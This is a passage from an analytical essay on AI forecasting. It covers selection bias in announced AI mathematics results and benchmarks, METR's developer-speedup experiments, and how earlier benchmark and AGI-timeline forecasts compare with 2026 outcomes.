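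Developers choose which successes to announce. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't learn how many problems the model failed to solve. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of results, and outsiders had to guess at the success rate. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would imply a success rate of 2%. A reply to a reader at Understanding AI gave a guess of 1% to 5% at most. Readers who see only ten solutions can't tell whether the model solves 10% of such problems and tried 100, or solves 0.25% and tried 4,000.

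News coverage filters the results again. Suppose a model solves 9% of the problems it tries, and a reader hears about 90% of its successes but only 10% of its failures. Successes would then make up 47% of the results the reader hears about.

### Biases that understate progress

Other choices make AI look worse than it is. Testers often leave out questions that current models can already answer, since those are no use for measuring future models. To build the *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark, Bloom picked 68 of 652 Erdős problems for their difficulty and mathematical interest. All 68 were still open in August 2026, so the benchmark excludes anything AI had solved by then. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the others solved none. Those scores alone understate what AI achieved in mathematics that year.

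The same filtering can exaggerate how fast AI improves afterwards. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the testers keep only the 500 or so that it gets wrong, so its recorded score is zero. A second model that is no better, but happens to get different questions right, would score about 50%. Real benchmarks are less extreme, but part of the rapid early rise on a benchmark that testers filtered this way may be due to chance rather than better models.

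Old benchmarks have the opposite problem, because they stop showing gains once the best models get nearly everything right. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that basically every frontier model has reached gold-medal standard at the latest International Mathematical Olympiad, so reaching that standard no longer shows which model is best. If scores follow the usual S-shaped curve, an improvement that would raise a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 98.2% only to 99.3%. On a 100-question test, that is about one more correct answer, which a single mistake in the answer key could hide.

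Finally, companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. OpenAI's ten August results came from an internal version of Astra, which the public couldn't use until September. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis using internal Claude models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a four-month delay before release puts public models slightly more than one doubling behind. But companies announce what their unreleased models are good at, and outsiders can't test those models for weaknesses. Forecasters will therefore underestimate the best AI if they rely on public models, and may overestimate it if they rely on announcements about internal ones.

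### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

When OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts in October 2026, it also disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372, or roughly 9%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Full solutions therefore make up about 6% of the problems tried. Results with a complete computer-checked proof make up about 4%. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, but that is too few to change these figures much.

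Knowing how many problems were attempted strengthens the evidence, because it rules out luck as an explanation for the 372 results in October. A model that could solve only 0.5% of such problems would be expected to get results on about 20 out of 4,000, and getting 372 would be practically impossible. The ten solutions in August could still have been explained by luck and a very large number of attempts. The number of problems attempted also shows that AI can't yet solve most open problems, since it produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of them.

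Counting failed attempts also raises the apparent cost of each result. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot plan. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert that to between $100 and $1,000. But someone who wants a new theorem also has to pay for the attempts that fail. If those took as long as the successes, each result required about 32 hours of thinking and cost $1,000 to $11,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

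The release's most striking result probably took far more computing. It was a proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a large region where nobody had been able to exclude them. (The full Riemann hypothesis, proved the following month, goes further.) Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't use its standard procedure for this result, and they infer that it took much more than three hours of computing. Pairing the best result with the average computing time would make the model look better than it is.

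The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI put on its list. The margin of error from chance alone is about one percentage point, but the choice of problems could easily change the rate by much more. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%. Adding easier problems would raise the rate, and adding famous ones that nobody has solved would probably lower it. To measure progress with such a rate, OpenAI would have to give its next model the same 4,000 problems, including the ones already solved, and keep the solutions out of the model's training data.

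The 3,600 failures imply very little about AGI, because people had failed on the same problems. A system could meet the definition of AGI and still solve none of them, since the definition requires it to match people only at what people can do. Because people had also failed on the problems the model solved, its successes show that it exceeds most human mathematicians at one kind of task, but they don't show whether it can do the rest of a mathematician's job.

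A fairer comparison uses problems that people have managed to solve. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) gave several AI systems ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research, and referees reported on the solutions. The best model got six or seven right in June 2026, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, and stronger models have come out since. But the results include the AI systems' failures as well as their successes, and the failures are informative because people had solved all ten problems.

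### The 100 most-discussed problems

OpenAI picked its own 4,000 problems. djbinder instead ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before the study. That is more than were solved in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, with at most four in any one year.

This is stronger evidence than a developer's announcement because the rule for choosing problems doesn't depend on whether AI can solve them. A problem still counts among the 100 if AI failed to solve it or if no company thought it worth trying. The list also provides a baseline of fewer than 32 solutions in 34 years, which is less than half a solution every six months. The recent pace is therefore at least 68 times the earlier average.

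The list is also some evidence against the suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which can be easier to search for than proofs. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

A list that keeps changing is much harder to interpret. Willems tracks the Erdős problems website, where the resolved share has risen from 35.5% to 47.2% since the first snapshot. Over the same period, the website's editors added 229 problems, and the number still unresolved rose from 640 to 645. If many of the new problems were already solved when they were added, the resolved share would have risen even if nobody had solved anything in that time.

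Rankings can also depend on AI. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare problems in pairs and rank them by importance. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's release included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500, or 18%. That is twice the rate for all the problems OpenAI tried, which is odd if important problems are harder. Part of the explanation may be that ProofAtlas can rank a problem and its generalisation separately, so one proof may settle several entries. Famous problems also have larger literatures for a model to draw on.

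djbinder's list has some biases left too:

- The ranking dates from December 2026, after the results were in. If it counts papers from that year, a problem may have made the list partly because AI had just solved it.
- A problem solved in 1995 had fewer years to collect mentions as an open problem than one that lasted until 2026. The ranking may therefore leave out some older human successes and understate the normal pace.
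- djbinder looked at these six months because something remarkable had happened in them. The fair comparison is with the best earlier six months, not the average.
- Companies have an incentive to aim at famous problems, so a third of the top 100 doesn't imply a third of all open problems.
- Some of the solutions came from people with heavy AI assistance, so they don't all measure what AI can do alone.

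None of these seems large enough to explain the jump. Even if the ranking missed two out of every three earlier solutions, the recent pace would be more than 20 times the old average. Even if the four solutions in the record year had all come in the same half of that year, 32 would still be eight times as many.

Comparing the lists shows how much the choice of problems matters:

| List | How problems got onto it | Solved |
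|---|---|---|
| First Proof, second batch | Came up in mathematicians' own research | 6 or 7 of 10 |
| djbinder's top 100 | Most mentions in papers | 32 of 100 within six months |
| ProofAtlas | Language models' view of importance | 90 of 500 |
| OpenAI, October | Chosen by OpenAI | 372 of about 4,000, some only in part |
| FrontierMath Open Problems | Unsolved, with answers a program can check | 3 of 50 |
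| FrontierMath Erdős | Hard, interesting and still open in August 2026 | 2 of 68 |

The figure for FrontierMath's Open Problems comes from Understanding AI, which adds that the three solved problems were among the less interesting ones. The models and budgets differed between rows, so the table isn't a ranking of difficulty. But all the results date from 2026, and someone could make AI look strong or weak at mathematics by choosing which row to cite.

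### Programmers who wouldn't work without AI

In METR's research on programmers, selection lowered an estimate. In early 2025 METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers working on software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster.

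METR started a larger version later that year and reported on it in February 2026. This time, developers who had taken part before finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster. Both confidence intervals included zero effect. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger, because the developers who valued AI most had become less likely to take part. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and some developers refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

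Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit, but it can't correct for the ones they leave out. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and saves 5% on the rest. The average saving is 20%, but if the developer submits only tasks of the second kind, even a perfectly run experiment will find a saving of 5%.

METR knows the direction of this bias but not its size, so the experiment gives something like a lower bound on the speedup. Asking developers for their own estimates wouldn't be a good substitute, since in the first experiment they misjudged even whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down. This kind of bias also gets worse as AI improves, because fewer people will agree to work without it. The real speedup could then increase while the measured one stays the same.

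### Which evidence survives correction

Selection bias barely affects results on problems listed long before AI could attempt them. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, so nobody could have picked them to make AI look good. Mathematicians had solved one by 2020, and at least two of the other six, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved in 2026. djbinder's top 100 is nearly as good a sample and much larger. A single announced success is good evidence that AI can do something at least once, which Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls an "existence proof", but poor evidence of how often AI can do it.

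An unrepresentative choice of tasks distorts estimates of the rate of progress less than estimates of current ability. If it makes every model's time horizon look three times too long, the doubling time is still correct, because the error cancels when one model is compared with the next. This holds only while the bias stays the same size. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks than they did in 2023, so the gap between models' performance on benchmark tasks and on ordinary work has probably grown, which may explain some of the apparent speedup since then.

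The benchmark biases run in opposite directions but affect different kinds of work, so they don't simply cancel. Saturated tests and unreleased models hide progress mostly on checkable work, where AI is already strong. The preference for tasks that are easy to grade hides weakness on everything else. After correcting for these biases, AI should look somewhat better at mathematics and programming than the average benchmark suggests, and worse at work that needs judgment.

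There is much less evidence about work that requires judgment. Epoch AI tested models on work from one small organisation, the *TASTE* test has 92 pairs of proposals, and few of METR's tasks require judgment. These tests also have selection problems, since researchers looking for the limits of AI will tend to choose tasks they expect it to do badly. Yet they are the most direct evidence on whether AGI is near. A forecaster can be close to certain that AI has made extraordinary progress on checkable problems and still be unsure of the likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on how far that progress extends to work that few people have tested.

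## How did short-range forecasts from 2021 and 2022 turn out?

To choose a likelihood ratio, a forecaster has to judge how probable the progress since 2020 looked before it happened. Hindsight makes that hard, but in 2021 and 2022 some people wrote down what they expected. Nobody can score their dates for AGI yet, but many of their shorter-range forecasts have come due.

### The first forecasts on MATH and MMLU

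In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. The forecasters predicted the best score that AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level.

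The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and more than 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected such fast progress. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so AI made almost four years of expected progress in one. On MMLU they forecast 57.1%, and the result was 68%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress was also somewhat faster than they expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether image-recognition systems can correctly classify pictures altered to fool them.

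The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of luck. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a model whose results were published on 30 June, the day the forecasts fell due. If they had been published a day later, the best score on 30 June would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But Minerva's score would still have been far above the forecast for June 2023, which was 21%.

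Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution the forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained why the MMLU result fell outside his 90% range. He thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile anyway. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave AI only about a one in four chance of scoring above 50.3% by 2026, a score it had already reached in 2022.

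Steinhardt suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse, although his evidence is only anecdotal. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, made up of 80 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accurate forecasts) and 89 experts. Over four stages, they made forecasts, tried to persuade each other and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

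By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
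| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These probabilities are inferred from participants' forecasts. For a test score, participants gave points on a distribution, such as the median and the 95th percentile (the score they thought AI had only a 5% chance of exceeding). A curve through those points gives the chance of a score at least as high as the real one. For the Olympiad, they forecast the year AI would win gold.

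The results therefore depend on how well people can judge the tails of a distribution, which takes practice. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares his forecast for MATH in 2024 with that of the tournament's AI experts. The medians were almost identical, at 80.7% and 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He thinks most novices don't realise how wide the range needs to be. A group can have a roughly accurate median and still assign too little probability to a very high score.

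The superforecasters' errors on MATH were not limited to the tails of their forecasts. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th-percentile forecast for 2024 was 55%, barely above Minerva's 2022 score, though they raised their forecasts in the final stage. Steinhardt acknowledges that they may have run out of time in the first stage, and that the experts may have done better partly because they had already heard about Minerva.

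If the three test scores had been independent, the superforecasters' joint probability for them would be 9.3% × 7.2% × 20.1%, or about 1 in 740. But benchmark scores tend to rise together, which makes the joint probability higher. If these three had been perfectly linked, so that the least likely score guaranteed the other two, the joint probability would be 7.2%, the smallest of the three.

| Link between the three scores | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
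|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.3% | 0.13% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 9% | 1.7% |
| Perfectly linked | 21.4% | 7.2% |

The middle row assumes that the uncertainties follow a bell curve. The true correlation may well be higher than 0.5, and with 0.8 the superforecasters' figure is about 4%. The results were a mild surprise for the experts, of a kind that good forecasters have quite often, but a serious one for the superforecasters. Including the Olympiad makes the superforecasters' surprise more serious, because their forecasts imply a probability of no more than 2.3% for all four outcomes together, even if the outcomes were perfectly linked.

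These are group figures, so they don't describe any one person's view. They also cover only the four AI questions with the most striking results and leave out other questions about AI progress from the tournament that have resolved.

Participants weren't too cautious about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

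Across all the questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Neither group beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but there was still no sign that it beat extending the trend.

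### Did forecasters correct their mistakes?

In July 2022, just after the MATH surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2023. The results were slightly lower than his median forecast on MATH (41st percentile) and slightly higher on MMLU (66th percentile). The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right but again put MMLU far too low. Their median was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

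Not every forecast about AI in those years was too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reviews another set of questions, some about things like the number of new research papers. The Metaculus crowd only narrowly beat chance, and the review finds no clear pattern in the biggest misses. Most of these questions came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

By the end of 2024 forecasters had several years of rapid progress to learn from. A survey by the group AI Digest then asked people to predict where AI would be at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI analysed the results:

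| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 matches human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

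The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is a big improvement on 2021 and 2022, when nearly all the misses on language and mathematics tests were in the same direction. For SWE-bench Verified, some people argued that scores rise quickly in the middle of the S-curve and that companies train their models specifically for it. Epoch AI considers both arguments sound and can't explain why the score didn't reach 90%.

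AI Digest's participants were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that the earlier forecasters had learned from their mistakes. AI Digest recruited its 421 participants largely through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about the pace of progress from the start. They also forecast only a year ahead, whereas the tournament's questions about test scores ran to 2024.

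The same people badly underestimated revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the true figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from the correct starting point gives only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew nearly fivefold. Participants overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

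A panel with more typical experts still underestimated progress on benchmarks at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best models had each solved one when the panel received the question.

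### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the same panel forecast the longest METR time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. The longest such horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

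The public's forecast was therefore too low within three weeks. The other two would also be too low once the 80% horizon grew by about 13%, which takes about five weeks even at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days. By November, the longest 50% horizon was more than three times as long as in February. METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the 80% horizon has almost certainly passed all three medians.

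The panel's longer-range forecast looks worse. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Extrapolating from the May measurement, the horizon would reach eight hours in early October 2026 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or at the end of January 2027 if it doubled every 196 days.

Cotra's forecasts for the 50% horizon show how easily a correction can go too far. In January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, she thought that forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. The latest measurement, about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast and well short of her March guess. Astra came out in September, and one more doubling by the end of December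 would give about 80 hours. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since both forecasts.

In January Cotra also made ten forecasts about concrete achievements, giving five of them about an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and the other five about 20%. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play. Progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, a bit ahead in games, and roughly on track in video and event planning. AI was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

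### What wrong benchmark forecasts imply for AGI dates

Cotra doesn't think these results should automatically raise her probability of much larger milestones, such as AI that can replace an AI company's researchers. She picked the ten achievements partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

Suppose that in 2022 a forecaster expected AI to master the standard benchmarks by 2030 and to reach AGI in 2050, after 20 more years of work on abilities that benchmarks don't measure. AI then masters the benchmarks in 2026, in half the expected time. If the other abilities still take 20 years, AGI arrives in 2046, only four years earlier than forecast. If they also take half as long as expected, it arrives in 2036. The benchmark forecast is equally wrong in both cases, so we can't use that error to tell which date is right.

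People with similar expectations about test scores can therefore disagree widely about AGI. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median date for AGI was around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. An important part of their disagreement is how closely benchmarks track progress toward AGI. When scores rise faster than expected, someone with Erdil's view can leave their AGI forecast almost unchanged and point out that the models with the highest scores still don't meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

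But this defence works only for someone who held that view beforehand. A forecaster who in 2022 expected AGI to be far off because AI would struggle with contest mathematics has lost a reason for that belief. If forecasters could decide afterwards that contest mathematics never mattered, no evidence could change their forecasts.

The revenue forecasts are harder to explain away, because customers pay for usefulness, not test scores. They suggest AI was becoming useful faster than even an optimistic group expected. But revenue can also rise because more people start using abilities AI already had, so a fivefold increase doesn't mean AI became five times as capable of replacing workers.

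### Were accurate forecasters right about the long run?

So far, the people with the best short-range records don't agree about the long range. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than everyone else, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance.

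The median date for human-level AI in that survey was 2030. People who gave later dates were equally accurate, which is a good reason not to infer from accurate benchmark forecasts that AI is on track for 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that such forecasts from this kind of group would naively suggest that it is. Three of the project's staff, who are known for expecting AGI soon, finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That is impressive, but it covers only staff who agreed to be named, and all three did worst on a benchmark where they had expected too much progress.

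The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. This isn't a strong test of views about AGI, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and someone can be good at predicting the price of hydrogen without knowing much about language models.

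Comparing the two groups on AI alone favours the experts, who had shorter timelines. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the three test results, the experts had given them about five times the probability that the superforecasters had. The experts also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, against 1% from the superforecasters. Someone who trusted both groups equally in 2022 would have put that chance at 5%. Giving the experts five times the weight because of the test results raises it to 7.7%. This assumes that the group that forecast test scores better also forecasts AGI better, which two groups aren't enough to establish.

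The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Besides the one about Bostrom, they include one on the share of people in rich countries who are in the workforce, which would be better evidence about AGI than another mathematics test.

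## Do the AGI estimates published from 2020 to 2022 now look too low?

An estimate can be too low because events have contradicted it, because informed people now give higher numbers, or because it was unreasonable given the evidence its author had. These possibilities need separate answers. For example, a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on a clear morning may be reasonable, even if everyone is saying 90% by lunchtime.

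### What events have contradicted

Events can't yet contradict an estimate for 2036 or 2100, because neither date has come and AGI hasn't arrived. Even in 2036, the outcome will be only modest evidence for one forecast over another. Davidson gave AGI an 8% chance by then, while Cotra's revised forecast of 2022 gave transformative AI a 35% chance. If both arrive by 2036, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally would end up with 81% of their trust in Cotra's, which gave that outcome 4.4 times the probability that Davidson's did. If neither arrives, they would end up with 59% of their trust in Davidson's, which gave that outcome 1.4 times the probability that Cotra's did (92% against 65%).

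Some related forecasts have proved wrong. Computing power grew much faster than Davidson assumed, and AI researchers greatly underestimated how soon AI would solve hard mathematical problems. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top conferences. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before that date.

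AI has beaten expectations most in mathematics, so an error of 28 years there doesn't mean the researchers' AGI dates are off by 28 years. But the error is still a reason not to put much trust in their dates for any distant milestone, because they answered two years after ChatGPT came out, when they had already seen a good deal of fast progress.

### Early and current forecasts

Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Its median was about 2050. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040 and put the probability of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her probability for 2036 had risen by 20 percentage points, from 15%, but her probability for 2050 had risen by only about 10, from about 50%. So about half of the probability she added before 2036 came from the years between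 2036 and 2050, and the rest came from "later or never".

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group whose *FAQ* on its methods lists surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 survey included the question about mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on the October 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. The median for the full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116.

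In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

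Metaculus forecasters have much shorter timelines. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for AGI had fallen from 50 years away to five by 2025, even on questions that require the AGI to have some robotics ability. On 4 September, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update gave the Metaculus median as February 2033.

The AI Futures Project itself expects AGI even sooner. It forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to another reader's comment, the August median of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, was November 2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) gave a 35% to 65% chance that such an AI will arrive before 2028.

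Of all these forecasts, only Davidson's takes the outside view:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Approach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | Inside view, based on computing power | 15% by 2036, median about 2050 |
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI at no more than human cost | Outside view | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines better than people at every task | Survey | Median 2060 |
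| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | Inside view, revised | 35% by 2036, median about 2040 |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Survey | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | 2025 | AGI, by specified tests | Crowd forecast | About five years away |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | AI better than top-tenth professionals at non-physical work | Survey | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2050 |
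| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | Survey | 80% by 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Inside view, model and judgment | Median November 2028 |
| Metaculus | September 2026 | AGI | Crowd forecast | Median February 2033 |
| AI Futures Project staff | November 2026 | AI as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks | Inside view, models and judgment | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

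### Why the current dates differ so much

Definitions account for a good part of the spread. In the 2023 survey, the same population of researchers gave dates 69 years apart for machines that beat people at every task and for the full automation of labor. Sarma and colleagues note that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines. But employers would be very unlikely to wait 69 years to use machines that do everything better than their staff. Respondents probably also pictured something different when asked about labor instead of tasks, which suggests that neither date reflects a very settled opinion.

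Sarma and colleagues report that changing how the question is framed can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The estimates shifted by about as much, 13 years, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is the obvious explanation for most of that shift. But AI Impacts also recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023 and changed the order of some questions, which may account for part of it. Only 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey responded.

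For very unlikely events, wording can matter far more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and listed some other rare events for comparison, the median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. Wording can't change AGI dates that much, since few people think AGI is a one-in-a-million event. But the panel's AGI question asks when most panelists will *agree* that AGI exists, and judging by the argument over GPT-6 Astra, that could be well after AGI arrives.

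Forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention or other deliberate slowdown. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 under this condition, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. The unconditional probability is then 37.5%. A forecaster who thinks governments will probably intervene could accept all the project's claims about the technology and still give a much later date.

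The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes them look closer to Davidson's forecast than they are. The panel's experts think AGI this century is four times as likely as Davidson did, yet their median date on that assumption, 2050, is later than his. Davidson gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100, which implies a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 if it arrives by 2100. Spreading the other 12 percentage points evenly over the rest of the century puts his median, on the same assumption, in 2046. The true figure is probably earlier because, as Open Philanthropy's summary of his report explains, fast growth in researchers and computing power raises the probability in the next few decades.

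Another mistake is comparing different summaries of the same forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says several newspapers did this. The project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted the course of events its authors considered most likely. In early 2026 some newspapers compared the most likely year from that scenario with Kokotajlo's new median and reported a larger delay than had occurred. His median moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026.

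Finally, survey estimates depend on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 90% of the people who took AI Digest's survey expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. Many respondents were junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. A survey that recruits through conferences gets later dates than one that recruits through a newsletter for people who already worry about AI, and neither sample was chosen to represent all well-informed people.

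### Are the early estimates lower than informed people would now give?

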